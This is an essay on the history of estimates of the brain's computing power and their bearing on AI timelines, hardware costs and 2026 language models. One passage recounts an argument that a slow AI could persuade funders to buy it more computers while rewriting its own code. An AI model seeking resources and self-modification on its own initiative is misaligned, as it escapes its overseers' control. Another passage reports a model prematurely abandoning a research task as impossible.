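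The Deerings also argued that the brain has much spare tissue because it is delicate and exposed to danger. They said a person can lose half the brain with only a slight fall in IQ. Leitl objected to the word "redundancy". Damaged brains get worse gradually and reassign some functions to other areas, but a small injury in the wrong place can abolish an ability altogether, and nobody could lose every second or third neuron at random without noticing. If IQ barely changes after the loss of a hemisphere, he thought, that shows a weakness in IQ as a measure. He added that computers built from molecules would have so many faulty parts that they would need similar protection, so a machine might need spare hardware too. Even if the Deerings were right about the hemisphere, leaving out half the brain would reduce the hardware estimate only by a factor of two.

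An Extropians post from June 1999 left open whether the brain's redundancy means an AI could need less hardware. Reliable artificial neurons might need much less memory without that redundancy, but the usual speed estimates might equally be too low because of computing in the dendrites.

The Deerings' third reason was that evolution produces inefficient methods, which an intelligent designer could improve. Leitl asked what evolution was supposed to be inefficient compared with, since it had produced intelligent designers from a soup of chemicals. Some neuroscientists thought that the brain itself plans by generating random variations and selecting among them. Programs that imitate evolution already beat human engineers at a few narrow design tasks, and had earned the computer scientist John Koza some patents. These points defend evolution as a way of searching for designs, but they don't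 answer the Deerings' claim that the brain, one of the designs evolution found, wastes computation.

The Deerings were largely right about firing rates. They objected to multiplying the number of neurons by their maximum firing rate, because most circuits are idle at any moment and a brain with every neuron firing at its maximum would be in something like a "super epilepsy". Later measurements, such as the much lower average rates Carlsmith gives, support them. Leitl called estimates based on average rates "complete hogwash" because they ignore the timing of pulses and any processing elsewhere in the cell. Researchers still don't know how much that processing matters.

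The last reason was that the brain is bad at technical problems and that many of its supposedly productive functions get in the way. Leitl answered that this did not establish any limit on the computation required, which seems right.

A fast desktop in 2002 performed perhaps three billion operations per second. Three doublings would raise that to about 2.4 × 10¹⁰, which the Deerings were claiming would be enough. If they were right about every reduction that can be given a number, lower firing rates might reduce Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁷ a thousandfold, leaving out the cerebellum fivefold, and removing the spare hemisphere twofold. That still leaves 10¹³, about 400 times the Deerings' figure. Better design would have to make up the difference, and the Deerings did not estimate how much it could save.

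Leitl's most important objection was that the Deerings were confusing raw computation, which he called "crunch", with an intelligent system. A kilogram of neurons floating in a dish has plenty of components but is not very intelligent. He also warned that even if an efficient design exists, finding it may take an enormous amount of computation.

Leitl had described such a search in October 2000. Each candidate would be a grid of simple units that change one another's states, with a "genome" specifying how the units behave, how they connect and how the connections change with experience. An evolutionary program would vary the genomes and keep the ones that did well at controlling a real or simulated body. He thought a rack of about a thousand signal-processing chips could hold a billion units and update them about a hundred times a second.

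Suppose the search has to try a million designs, and testing each one takes a day on one rack. A single rack would take about 2,700 years to test them all. Finishing in a year would take about 2,700 racks, even though the winning design runs on one. An estimate of what a finished brain does each second does not include the hardware needed for the search.

### Yudkowsky's count of the brain's software

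A year earlier, Yudkowsky (2001) had gone further than either side of that exchange. His SL4 message of April 2001, *Human-level software crossover date*, argued that brains and AI programs differ so radically that comparing their hardware is of little use. Neurons are slow, so the brain must reach conclusions in a few consecutive steps. He suspected that much of the brain's enormous parallel machinery serves as a cache, storing answers so that it doesn't have to work them out again. A processor that can take millions of steps in the same time has less need for a cache.

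He expected software to be the limit, so he tried to estimate how much of it the brain contains. Taking his figures from an encyclopedia of cognitive science, he divided the cortex's 20 billion neurons into 200 million minicolumns, thin vertical bundles of about 100 neurons each. He treated one minicolumn as equivalent to one call of a simple procedure, a short piece of code of about 20 instructions, and allowed every minicolumn one call per hundredth of a second. He stopped there, but his figures multiply out to a speed:

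200,000,000 calls × 100 per second × 20 instructions = 4 × 10¹¹ instructions per second

This is 250,000 times lower than the 10¹⁷ he had guessed in 1999 for his own AI design, and 250 times lower than Moravec's figure. The 10¹⁷ figure was already rough. *Meaning of life and calculating the human brain's computing power*, a message in the Extropians archive, quotes one derivation of it that multiplies a hundred billion neurons by a thousand synapses each and 200 signals per second, "plus a factor of five for good luck".

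Nearly all of the reduction comes from assuming that 20 instructions can replace 100 neurons, which have about 500,000 synapses by the encyclopedia's count. Yudkowsky gave no evidence that so short a procedure could do the neurons' work, and he counted only the cortex. His calculation shows how far an estimate can fall when someone assumes good software.

Yudkowsky used the genome to estimate the amount of design in the brain. If 2 percent of the genome is useful, and 30 percent of that specifies how the brain is organized, the brain's design takes up about 20 million base pairs, the "letters" of DNA. Each base pair holds two bits, so the total is about 5 megabytes, out of only 750 for the whole genome. Yudkowsky divided the 20 million base pairs among 25,000 hypothetical components of the cortex, which gave each one 800 base pairs, or 200 bytes. He estimated that the equivalent programming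 job would take about 600 major subprojects, for someone who knew exactly what they were doing.

Five megabytes is small, but it describes how to grow a brain rather than what an adult brain contains. The instructions work only inside a living cell, whose chemistry interprets them, and the child then learns from years of experience. A short program can also take an immense amount of computation to run and be very hard to find. Yudkowsky warned that the software an AI needs is "not even vaguely" analogous to the brain's. He expected a general intelligence to need 15 to 40 separate systems, although his count of the cortex had suggested 100.

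### A mind running a million times too slowly

If software is the limit, a program with the right design could be intelligent even on a very slow computer. Mike Linksvayer raised this possibility on the Extropians list in April 2000, after speakers at a symposium had said that existing computers lacked the storage and power for AI. He could see why storage mattered, but he asked why an intelligent program on "glacially slow hardware" couldn't just be a very slow AI.

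Another subscriber, Billy Brown, agreed that it could, but thought that a human-level AI running a million times slower than a person would be useless. Yudkowsky disagreed, arguing that the AI could still rewrite its own code, however slowly. It could leave most of its work to automatic processes and use conscious thought only briefly. It would run faster on next year's computers, and it might persuade IBM or another funder to pay for more computers in the meantime. Above all, its builders would know that they had solved the problem of intelligence, and could keep the program on a CD, ready for the first computer built by nanotechnology.

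Billy Brown replied that at a millionth of human speed, a ten-minute conversation would take almost 20 years, and just finding out whether the AI was as intelligent as a person would take decades. He would have accepted an AI that ran ten or a hundred times slower than a human, but he thought that even a research tool would stop being useful at a slowdown of a hundred to a thousand times. At a thousandth of human speed, the same conversation would take a week.

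Yudkowsky's case depends on the builders knowing that the program works before they have seen it do much. Programmers normally find mistakes by running a program, seeing what goes wrong and trying again, but at this speed they would hardly get a second try. Learning makes this worse, because an AI that needed 20 years' worth of experience to grow up would take 20 million years to get it. Next year's hardware wouldn't help much, since a millionfold improvement takes 20 doublings, or about 30 years if speed doubles every 18 months. So even a correct design has a minimum practical speed, which depends on how much its builders must learn from watching it.

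### The price of a human's worth of computing

In March 2002, Leitl forwarded a costing to a mailing list for people who built Beowulf clusters, supercomputers made by linking ordinary PCs. It assumed that human-level AI needs 100 TFlop/s, or 10¹⁴ arithmetic operations per second, which matches Moravec's estimate. At the prices of the day, that much computing cost $39.7 million. The costing then asked at what price a computer would become cheaper than a skilled employee. An employee costs $120,000 a year in total, a computer can work five times as many productive hours, and the hardware has five years to pay for itself:

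$120,000 × 5 × 5 = $3 million

Prices had to fall about thirteenfold to reach the crossover, or about 3.5 doublings in performance per dollar according to the costing. The chipmaker AMD planned to shrink its components enough by 2006 to cut the cost twentyfold, so the crossover was expected within four years.

Robert G. Brown (2002), a physicist at Duke University, replied in *Hardware Progress* that it was time to start on the software, which might take "a LOT more than four years". He thought the problem was algorithms. He argued that, for all anyone knew, existing computers could already be intelligent if programmed the right way, because their speed might make up for their lack of connections.

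He also doubted the cost estimate, which assumed the processors would run at their theoretical peak speed. Slow memory could cut real performance to a quarter or less, and making up for that alone would take two more doublings. An AI would probably consist of many parts that constantly exchange information, so the network between the machines could matter more than the processors, and networks were improving more slowly. It was also unclear whether floating-point arithmetic was the right thing to count.

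The answer depends far more on the brain estimate than on any of these corrections. At the same price per operation, and counting every kind of operation as equal, the estimates give very different crossovers:

| Estimate used | Operations per second | Cost in March 2002 | Doublings needed to reach $3 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2001 | 4 × 10¹¹ | $159,000 | None |
| Moravec | 10¹⁴ | $39.7 million | 3.7 |
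| Bostrom, upper figure | 10¹⁷ | $39.7 billion | 13.7 |
| Leitl | 10²⁰ | $39.7 trillion | 23.7 |

If computing power doubles every 18 months, computers would become cheaper than employees in late 2007 by Moravec's estimate and in the late 2030s by Leitl's. By Yudkowsky's estimate, they were already cheaper, and only the lack of a suitable program kept them from competing.

By 2009 supercomputers had passed Moravec's figure. That November, Matt Mahoney described the supercomputer Jaguar on the SL4 mailing list. Its peak speed was 2,332 TFlop/s, 23 times Moravec's figure. But he calculated that a neural network the size of a brain, with 10¹⁵ connections, would need 4,000 terabytes of memory, and Jaguar had only 299. There was also no known program that would have made it intelligent.

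### Can the brain supply the software?

The best-known statement of the software objection came from outside the mailing lists, in *One Half a Manifesto* (2000) by Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and virtual reality pioneer. Lanier attacked the belief that Moore's law would improve what computers can do as reliably as it improved their speed. He called it the "Great Shame" of his field that programmers were not writing much better software as computers got faster.

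Lanier gave the example of a program that indexed the files on his laptop for searching. It had taken an hour ten years earlier, but now had to run overnight on a far faster laptop. He had more files, and for many tasks doubling the amount of data more than doubles the work. Disk capacity had also grown faster than the speed of the connections to disks. Large programs accumulate old code that nobody dares remove, and a small mistake can stop a whole program, where a living system would only perform a little worse. If hardware kept improving and software didn't, he expected "a planet of helpdesks", with nearly everyone employed in keeping the computers running.

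Lanier was equally doubtful about Leitl's hope of letting software evolve. More than a decade of such work had produced some fascinating results but nothing that improved software in general. He suspected a trade-off between how quickly parts of a system can change and how much they can change. Germs, for example, soon adapt to a new drug but would take a very long time to evolve into owls.

A subscriber soon posted the essay to the Extropians' mailing list under the heading *Lanier's losing his edge?*, complaining of several non sequiturs and inviting the others to criticize it. The indexing story is weaker than it looks, because the program was doing a bigger job each year, whereas a brain-sized program would stay the same size while computers got faster. But this doesn't affect Lanier's main point, which is that someone has to write that program, and he saw no evidence that anyone could.

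Kurzweil agreed that hardware was necessary but not sufficient, and his reply, *One Half an Argument*, disputed Lanier's view of software. He noted that in 1985 a $5,000 speech recognition program knew 1,000 words, needed three hours of training and required pauses between words. By the time he wrote, a $50 program knew 100,000 words, needed five minutes of training and followed continuous speech. Kurzweil estimated that programmers' productivity doubled about every six years, and the price-performance of processors every year. With these estimates he conceded a good deal to Lanier, because over 30 years they make hardware a billion times better but programmers only 32 times more productive.

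Kurzweil therefore relied on another source of software, the brain. Researchers would scan it, work out what each region does and write programs that do the same. He thought this work had begun. Lloyd Watts had modeled more than a dozen brain regions involved in hearing and combined the models in a program that could pick out one speaker against background noise, which earlier speech recognition systems could not do. The brain has several hundred regions, and Kurzweil called it conservative to expect detailed models of all of them within 30 years. In *The Ascendance of Science and Technology* (2002), he shortened this to 25 years, or by 2027, and reported that few people still had doubts about the hardware. As late as 2020, researchers could not reproduce the behavior of even *C. elegans*, a worm with 302 neurons.

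Kurzweil's answer to the brittleness objection has held up better. He worked on pattern recognition, where programs such as neural networks organize themselves from examples and can behave in ways their designers did not foresee. He argued that such a system can become more complex without becoming more fragile, because nobody has to write the added complexity as explicit rules. Much of the progress in AI since then has come from neural networks that learn this way.

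The computer scientist Drew McDermott raised a different objection in *Kurzweil's argument for the success of AI* (2006). According to Proulx (2007), who lists it among three criticisms in a summary of Goertzel's reply, the objection is that even if people succeed in scanning a brain into a computer, they still won't understand intelligence. A working copy would be intelligent even if no one understood it, but it would have to reproduce the brain's mechanism in detail, so the hardware it needs would be closer to Leitl's 10²⁰ than to Moravec's 10¹⁴. Kurzweil therefore can't use the low hardware estimate for a method that copies the brain without understanding it.

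Kurzweil expected researchers to gain that understanding by studying the copy. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen later argued that they would run into a "complexity brake". According to AI Impacts' summary, *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, he argued that the brain turns out to be more complicated as scientists learn more about it, and that important discoveries come irregularly. Kurzweil's evidence was mostly about the growth of data, such as the speed and resolution of brain scans, which does not by itself provide a theory of how the brain works.

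Goertzel took a position between the two. In *Human-level artificial general intelligence and the possibility of a technological singularity* (2007), he found McDermott's arguments against self-improving AI unconvincing, but thought copying the brain was only one plausible route. As an alternative, he proposed raising AI systems in online virtual worlds, starting with something as simple as a talking parrot that would learn language from thousands of human players.

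Peter Voss, who was building an AI system commercially, rejected the brain as a guide altogether and considered existing hardware adequate. He thought reverse engineering the brain was a very hard way to solve the problem, because it could take many decades and used tools poorly suited to the job. He argued that engineers should work out what an intelligent system has to do, then find the best way to do it with the equipment they have. If he was right, estimates of the brain's computing capacity are of almost no use to an AI designer. But his claim was difficult to test, because when a program failed, its builders might not be able to tell whether it had the wrong design or too little computing power.

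### The case against forecasts from biology

Twenty years after his count of minicolumns, Yudkowsky argued that people should stop basing forecasts on such numbers. His main example was Moravec's 1988 prediction that human-level AI would arrive around 2010, when supercomputers would reach 10¹³ operations per second, Moravec's estimate for the brain at the time. The Jaguar supercomputer was more than 200 times faster than that in 2009, but human-level AI did not follow.

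In Yudkowsky's view, when AI arrives depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power a given amount of knowledge requires. Only the first is easy to graph. As knowledge grows, the hardware requirement falls, and AI arrives when the rising supply of computing power meets it. The brain's speed determines neither the supply nor the requirement. He compared forecasts based on that speed to reasoning that because a brain runs on about 20 watts, AI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts. Brains and chips clearly use energy too differently for this to work, and he thought they use computation just as differently.

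He was nonetheless confident that a machine could match a person with fewer operations than the brain uses. A neuron rarely fires more than 200 times a second, so the brain can take at most about 100 consecutive steps in half a second. A fast processor can imitate many slow parts working in parallel by taking their steps in turn, but adding more slow parts doesn't help with a calculation in which every step needs the result of the one before. This supports the claim that matching a person with fewer operations is possible in principle, but it doesn't show when anyone will know how to do it.

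Yudkowsky was directly criticizing a 2020 Open Philanthropy report on AI timelines. The report started from an estimate of the brain's computation, then added what Leitl had accused the Deerings of ignoring, the computation needed to produce the system. To calculate this, it estimated how large a neural network would have to be and how many examples it would need to learn from. Its median forecast was 2050. Yudkowsky noted that this was exactly 30 years after the report, and recalled the writer Charles Platt's rule that forecasts always put AI 30 years away.

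Yudkowsky also wrote a reply for his opponents, that the report allowed for growing knowledge by assuming that the computation needed for a fixed task halves every two to three years. He answered that the same assumption, applied to the past, implies that researchers in 2006 could have matched any AI achievement of 2021 with about 50 times the computing power. He found this absurd because some methods that worked in 2021 did not exist in 2006, and researchers then had no way to turn that much extra computation into better results.

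One can reply on Moravec's behalf that evolution, which can't plan ahead, built a general intelligence with about this much computation, so engineers with the same amount should not find it terribly hard to do the same. Yudkowsky objected that, by this reasoning, supercomputers should already have matched the vision and agility of spiders.

The most effective reply treats the brain estimate as, at most, an upper limit. If the method in the report would work, AI needs no more hardware than that method does, and it should come no later than the forecast, because people may find a method that needs less hardware first. If the method would not work, the forecast could be too early as easily as too late. Yudkowsky had wanted to call the estimate both worthless and predictably too high. He conceded that there was "some justice" in this objection and separated the two claims. He held that the estimate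 gave very little information about dates, and he believed on other grounds that the report's dates were too late.

He also conceded that anyone who insisted on using biology should use two figures: the computation needed to run a single brain, and the total computation evolution used to produce brains, which someone had once put at around 10⁴³ operations. People who know nothing about designing minds might have to repeat evolution's search. As they learn more, the computation they need falls toward that of running one brain, and he thought modern training methods had already reduced it by a factor of about 10¹⁰.

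The brain gives a useful upper limit on the hardware an AI needs only if the AI method works at that size. Yudkowsky doubted that it would. He mostly expected a GPT-type language model, enlarged to the size the report called human, to stop improving not very far beyond GPT-3, the best-known model of 2020. Language models have since improved far beyond GPT-3, with many changes to how companies train and run them. This progress makes the upper-limit argument stronger than it looked in 2021.

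## How much computation capable AI systems have used

Moravec and Bostrom both used their estimates of the brain's computing power to predict when computers would match it. Moravec expected home computers to reach 100 million MIPS, his figure for the brain, before 2030. Bostrom expected the fastest supercomputers to reach the same figure, 10¹⁴ operations per second, between 2004 and 2008. He expected them to reach his upper figure of 10¹⁷ in about 2015 if computing power doubled every 12 months, or in 2024 if it doubled every 18. Most of those years have passed, and some AI systems are now capable enough to compare with the estimates directly.

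### When computers passed the estimates

The TOP500 project ranks the world's fastest supercomputers twice a year by how quickly they solve a huge set of equations using 64-bit numbers. IBM's BlueGene/L was the first machine to pass Moravec's figure on this test. *NNSA/LLNL supercomputer breaks computing record* (2005) reported on March 24, 2005 that it had reached 135.3 trillion operations per second, and TOP500 (2005) listed it at 136.8 trillion that June. Tech Monitor put its price at about $100 million. The US government used it to help maintain nuclear weapons without test explosions.

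BlueGene/L was one of the two IBM machines that news reports compared to a brain in 2002. In an October 2005 postscript, Bostrom noted that BlueGene/L had passed Moravec's estimate, and that there seemed to have been no dramatic breakthrough in general AI in recent years.

Japan's K computer, which had a project budget of about $1.4 billion, reached 10.51 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2011). Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, ranked first in TOP500 (2018) with 122.3 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. It cost about $200 million, according to Bloomberg's *IBM, Nvidia Help U.S. Leapfrog China in Supercomputer Race* (2018).

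| Estimate of the brain | Operations per second | First supercomputer above it | Date | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 10¹⁴ | BlueGene/L | March 2005 | $100 million |
| Merkle, synapses | 10¹⁶ | K computer | November 2011 | $1.4 billion |
| Bostrom, upper figure | 10¹⁷ | Summit | June 2018 | $200 million |
| Leitl | 10²⁰ | None on the TOP500 list by November 2026 | | |

Bostrom's hardware forecasts were good. He started from a record supercomputer speed of 1.5 × 10¹² operations per second in December 1997. The record then doubled about every 13 months until the K computer in 2011, and each doubling since has taken nearly two years. He had also warned that Moore's law probably had little predictive power beyond about 2012, close to when the slowdown began.

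China's LineShine led the November 2026 list with 2.198 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, according to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*. Even the slowest machine on the list ran at 29 times Moravec's figure. All 500 together performed about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, a fifth of what Leitl thought running a copy of one brain would take.

AI companies now own much larger computers that are not on the list. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* cites a November 2026 count by the research group Epoch AI, in which the two largest AI data centers had the combined computing power of 2.12 million Nvidia H100 chips. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so the two sites average about 10²¹ operations per second each, ten times Leitl's figure.

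These operations are less precise than the ones TOP500 counts, and computers can do many more of them per second. Lux, a US government supercomputer with just over 4,000 AMD chips, performs 317 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 64-bit numbers, but up to 40 × 10¹⁸ on 4-bit numbers, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers*. One of its chips is therefore slightly slower than Moravec's estimate for the brain if we count 64-bit operations, but up to a hundred times faster if we count 4-bit ones. Nobody knows which precision makes for a fair comparison with a brain, though Carlsmith guessed that 8 bits would be enough for a synapse.

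Moravec's forecast about home computers also came true, at least for speed. In October 2022, Nvidia began selling the RTX 4090, a graphics card for video games that performs about 8 × 10¹³ operations per second on 32-bit numbers and more on shorter ones. It cost $1,599, or roughly $900 in 1998 money, and Moravec had hoped that hardware with the brain's computing capacity would cost about $1,000. His forecast for memory was far too high. By his rule of a megabyte per MIPS, the card should have had about 100 million megabytes, but it has 24,000, about 4,000 times less.

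Falling hardware prices had already made it possible to test the idea that AI would arrive once hardware was cheap enough. Grace (2015), of AI Impacts, calculated the hourly cost, at the time, of hardware matching each estimate of the brain's computation. It was about $3 for Moravec's estimate, $1,000 for Kurzweil's later estimate of 10¹⁶, and $100,000 for the 10¹⁸ that Sandberg and Bostrom estimated for a network of firing neurons. She estimated that hardware matching Moravec's figure had become cheaper than a $100-an-hour worker in about 2009. She remarked that if Moravec was right, and hardware mattered much more than software, the robot revolution would already be under way. Since it was not, at least one of those assumptions was wrong.

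### What a language model uses while it runs

A large language model writes text one token at a time. A token is a short word or a piece of a longer one. The model consists mainly of parameters, which are numbers that its developers set by training it on examples. To produce a token, a computer multiplies each parameter it uses by an input value and adds the result to a running total, so each parameter used takes two operations. Many recent models reduce computation by using only some of their parameters for each token.

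DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released for anyone to download in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them per token. Suppose it writes 50 tokens a second, around ten times as fast as most people read:

37,000,000,000 parameters × 2 operations × 50 tokens per second = 3.7 × 10¹² operations per second

This is 27 times less than Moravec's figure for the brain and below the bottom of Carlsmith's range, which starts at 10¹³. It is about nine times more than Yudkowsky's 2001 count of the cortex implies. The companies with the strongest models of 2026 don't publish those models' sizes, so outsiders can't do the same calculation for them. But a model with ten times as many active parameters would still use less than Moravec's 10¹⁴ at this speed.

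Bostrom thought human-level intelligence would probably need at least 10¹⁴ operations per second, even with very good optimization. Language models do a great deal of skilled work with less computation, but they don't refute his estimate because they still fall short of people at some things. The Deerings' much lower figure is still unsupported. The desktop they had in mind, at about 2.4 × 10¹⁰ operations per second, could run a model with some 240 million active parameters at 50 tokens a second. Models of that size can write fluent sentences but can't solve complex problems nearly as well as a person.

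Counting operations leaves out the time spent moving data. If each of DeepSeek-V3's parameters takes up one byte, the computer has to fetch 37 gigabytes from memory for every token, or 1,850 gigabytes a second. An RTX 4090 does arithmetic more than 20 times faster than the model needs, but its memory holds only 24 of the model's 671 gigabytes and delivers only about 1,000 gigabytes a second. The card therefore can't run the model at this speed, even though it can do nearly as much arithmetic as a brain by Moravec's estimate. Companies get around this by spreading a model over several chips and answering many users at once, so that each parameter they fetch is used in several conversations.

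The model's 671 gigabytes are about 1/150 of what Moravec allowed for the brain's synapses, and about 5,000 times what Landauer thought a person retains. A model that can discuss medieval law, organic chemistry and Portuguese grammar has learned far more facts than any one person, so we would expect it to exceed Landauer's figure.

The two-operations rule also leaves out the extra computation that long texts require. To produce each new token, a typical model compares the latest token with those before it, including the user's question, any documents and the model's own earlier output. With tens of thousands of earlier tokens, these comparisons can take more computation than everything else the model does, unless it is designed to skip most of them.

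The calculation also covers only one copy of a model writing one stream of text, and people increasingly use many copies for days at a time. One example is an attack on HAWK, a digital signature method designed to resist quantum computers. HAWK had survived two years of expert review when Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model, found a hidden symmetry in its mathematics. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that this cut the expected work of recovering a key for the smallest version of HAWK from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸.

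The attack took about 60 hours and $100,000 at Anthropic's prices for using its models. Several copies of the model worked in parallel and exchanged messages. Two of them investigated the decisive idea. One abandoned it as infeasible, but the other found a way to make it work, and after more messages both agreed that it did. A researcher who was not an expert in this kind of cryptography gave occasional guidance, mostly about organizing the work.

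That is about $1,700 an hour, 17 times the cost of the worker in Grace's comparison. An ordinary chat with a language model costs a tiny fraction of this, so the operations per second of a single stream are a poor measure of how much computation a hard problem needs.

In a second project, the same model improved an attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used encryption method. Anthropic reported that the model wrote a billion tokens. At 50 tokens a second, one copy would have needed 231 days, but the project took little more than a week. If the model were the size of DeepSeek-V3, writing those tokens would have taken about 7 × 10¹⁹ operations, which a brain performing 10¹⁵ operations per second would complete in less than a day. The true total was probably much higher, since the model may be far larger and had to process long texts as well as write them. Even a hundred times as many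 operations would take that brain only about three months.

Computation was not the first obstacle in the AES project, either. The early runs ended with the model stating that there was nothing easy to find in such a well-studied cipher. On the same hardware, it made progress only after a researcher told it that models tend to give up on problems they believe are impossible.

### Training takes far more

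A person also needs years of learning before they can do skilled work. At Carlsmith's figure of 10¹⁵ operations per second, a brain performs about 10²⁴ operations in its first 30 years. Training a language model takes roughly six operations per active parameter for each token of text, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. DeepSeek trained its model on 14.8 trillion tokens:

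37 × 10⁹ parameters × 6 operations × 14.8 × 10¹² tokens = 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

So training took about as much computation as three people's brains perform in their first 30 years, although the model uses much less than a brain when it runs. Larger companies have used much more computation for training. Epoch AI estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, which it released in July 2025. That is 500 times one person's 30-year total, or only five times if Bostrom's 10¹⁷ is the right figure for the brain.

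Companies rarely publish such totals, but the size of their data centers shows how much computation was possible by late 2026. A site with a million H100s, running at 40 percent of its top speed for 100 days, performs about 3.5 × 10²⁷ operations. By Carlsmith's figure, the brains of 3,500 people perform that much computation while growing up.

Models also need far more examples than people do. Someone who listened to speech at 150 words a minute, 16 hours a day, would hear 1.6 billion words in 30 years. DeepSeek's training text was about 7,000 times longer. Part of the difference may be that people are born with brains that evolved to learn quickly from the world around them, while a model's parameters start as random numbers. The 30-year total does not include what evolution contributed.

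These totals support Leitl's warning about how much computation it takes to find an efficient design. Moravec had also predicted that big computers at the factory, perhaps with 1,000 times the power of a robot's own, would process large sets of examples, and that the makers would copy the results into many robots. He was right about the arrangement, but 1,000 was much too low. DeepSeek's main training run averaged about 7 × 10¹⁷ operations per second over about 54 days, nearly 200,000 times the rate one copy of the model uses to write.

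Copying also undermines Moravec's argument that AI would have to wait for cheap hardware. He asked why anyone would tie up a $20 million computer to make one artificial human when millions of real ones were available. But a company that trains a model once can run as many copies as it has computers for, so it can afford to spend far more than one worker is worth. AI companies now buy so many of the best chips and so much memory that only 27 new systems joined the November 2026 TOP500 list, the fewest in its history.

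Moravec claimed more broadly that AI improves when its researchers get faster computers. He pointed out that from 1960 to 1990 most AI programs ran on machines of about 1 MIPS, because budgets shrank as fast as computer prices. At that speed, training DeepSeek-V3 would have taken about 100 billion years, so a researcher who had the complete design in 1980 could not have discovered that it worked.

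Bostrom was less successful in predicting how machines would learn. He thought software would come from neuroscience, and made "a wild guess" that researchers would know the brain's basic principles well enough in about 15 years. He doubted backpropagation, the standard way of training artificial neural networks, which works backward from each error to find how much every parameter contributed to it. He thought it worked for networks of up to a few thousand neurons but scaled badly, and that it needed someone to supply the right answer for every output. Developers now use backpropagation to train models with hundreds of billions of parameters. No one has to supply the right answers when a language model first learns to predict the next token, because the text already contains them.

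### What the systems of 2026 still get wrong

By late 2026, AI systems were finding flaws in software and ciphers that experts had missed, and had proved long-open mathematical conjectures. They were still less reliable at some tasks most people find easy, especially interpreting pictures.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple questions, such as counting the coffee mugs in front that have no steam rising from them, or naming the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The five best models answered between 96 and 98 percent correctly on a single try. When they had to be right every time, over repeated tries and close variants of the same question, their average fell to 85.8 percent. Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of all wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped far less on visual perception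 than on text.

These results overstate how often models fail at everyday tasks, because Kelly and colleagues built the test from questions that at least one of five models had already got wrong. The 73 percent also depends on how many of the questions involve pictures. But two other groups found the same weakness with different questions. *HumanSightBench* (2026) has 2,876 visual questions, from reading text to tracking objects, that ordinary people can reliably answer but models consistently struggled with. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorted 8,573 failures by 24 models and attributed 53 percent to misperceiving something visible (such as which way an object faces), 41 percent to misjudging something the picture only implied (such as how many objects are hidden behind an obstacle), and only 5 percent to faulty reasoning.

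This matters for the brain estimates because Moravec based his on vision. He allowed 10⁹ instructions per second for the retina, and a running language model uses thousands of times more, so when a model miscounts mugs, the reason is probably not too little computation. More likely, the first stages of processing turn the picture into a limited set of numbers and lose details that later reasoning cannot recover. However, people count mugs with the cortex, and Moravec's estimate assumes that a program could do the cortex's work with as little computation, relative to its volume, as the retina's. Nobody has written a program that sees as reliably as a person, so this assumption remains untested.

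Moravec also described the order in which machines would catch up, picturing human abilities as a landscape and computer power as a rising flood. Arithmetic and memorization were lowlands, already under water. Chess and theorem proving were foothills, which the water had just reached. Locomotion, hand–eye coordination and social interaction were mountain peaks that would stay dry for up to another half century. This order has been roughly right for theorems and vision, but less so for social interaction, at least in writing, where language models became good at conversation well before robots could reliably tidy a kitchen.

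Moravec argued that people are good at what their ancestors needed to survive and bad at most other things, so the computation a machine needs to match a person at one task does not measure the capacity of the person's brain. His *Rise of the Robots* says that people use hundreds of billions of neurons to do sums in minutes that a few hundred neurons, suitably rewired, could do in milliseconds. He estimated that a person working as a general-purpose calculator manages less than one instruction per second, whereas Kasparov's match with Deep Blue, taken alone, would suggest that the brain performs the equivalent of 3 × 10¹² instructions per second.

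The 3.7 × 10¹² operations per second that a language model uses is also an upper limit on the computation needed for the work the model does well, because a better-designed model could use less. A brain does other things while producing a sentence, such as keeping the speaker upright and watching the listener's face. If a tenth of the brain were occupied with the sentence, Moravec's estimate would allow 10¹³ operations per second for it, less than three times what the model uses. But nobody has measured how many operations per second the brain uses for this.

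## Whether the brain does something no computer can

Moravec, Leitl and the others disagreed about how many operations per second a mind needs, but they all assumed that some number is enough. Penrose denied this in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He argued that human mathematicians can recognize truths that no computer program could reach, however fast it ran.

### The argument from Gödel's theorem

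Penrose relied on a 1931 theorem by the logician Kurt Gödel about formal systems, which consist of precisely stated axioms and rules for deriving theorems from them. A program can follow such rules, so it can list a system's theorems for as long as it runs. Conversely, the mathematical statements that a program would ever accept, together with their logical consequences, make up a formal system.

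Gödel showed how to write, for any formal system that covers basic arithmetic, a sentence about whole numbers that amounts to "this system does not prove this sentence". If the system proved this Gödel sentence, the sentence would be false, and the system could also prove the sentence's opposite by checking the proof. A consistent system, which never proves both a statement and its opposite, therefore cannot prove its Gödel sentence, so the sentence is true.

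The Oxford philosopher John Lucas used this result against mechanical theories of the mind in 1961, and Penrose developed the argument further. It runs as follows:

1. Suppose a program can match a human mathematician. Then some formal system, F, proves exactly what the mathematician can establish.
2. The mathematician can see that F is consistent.
3. The mathematician can therefore see that F's Gödel sentence is true.
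4. F cannot prove that sentence.
5. So the mathematician can establish something that F cannot, which contradicts the supposition.

*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) gives a shorter version based on Gödel's second theorem. No consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency, but people seem able to see that many such systems are consistent.

The weak point is the second step. Gödel's reasoning shows only that *if* F is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true, and F can prove this conditional statement itself. To go further than F, the mathematician must know that F is consistent. That may be easy for the ordinary arithmetic of whole numbers, but F has to cover everything the mathematician could ever establish. Experts have been wrong about much simpler systems. Gottlob Frege spent years deriving arithmetic from a few axioms that he took to be laws of logic, and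 in 1902 Bertrand Russell showed him that they led to a contradiction.

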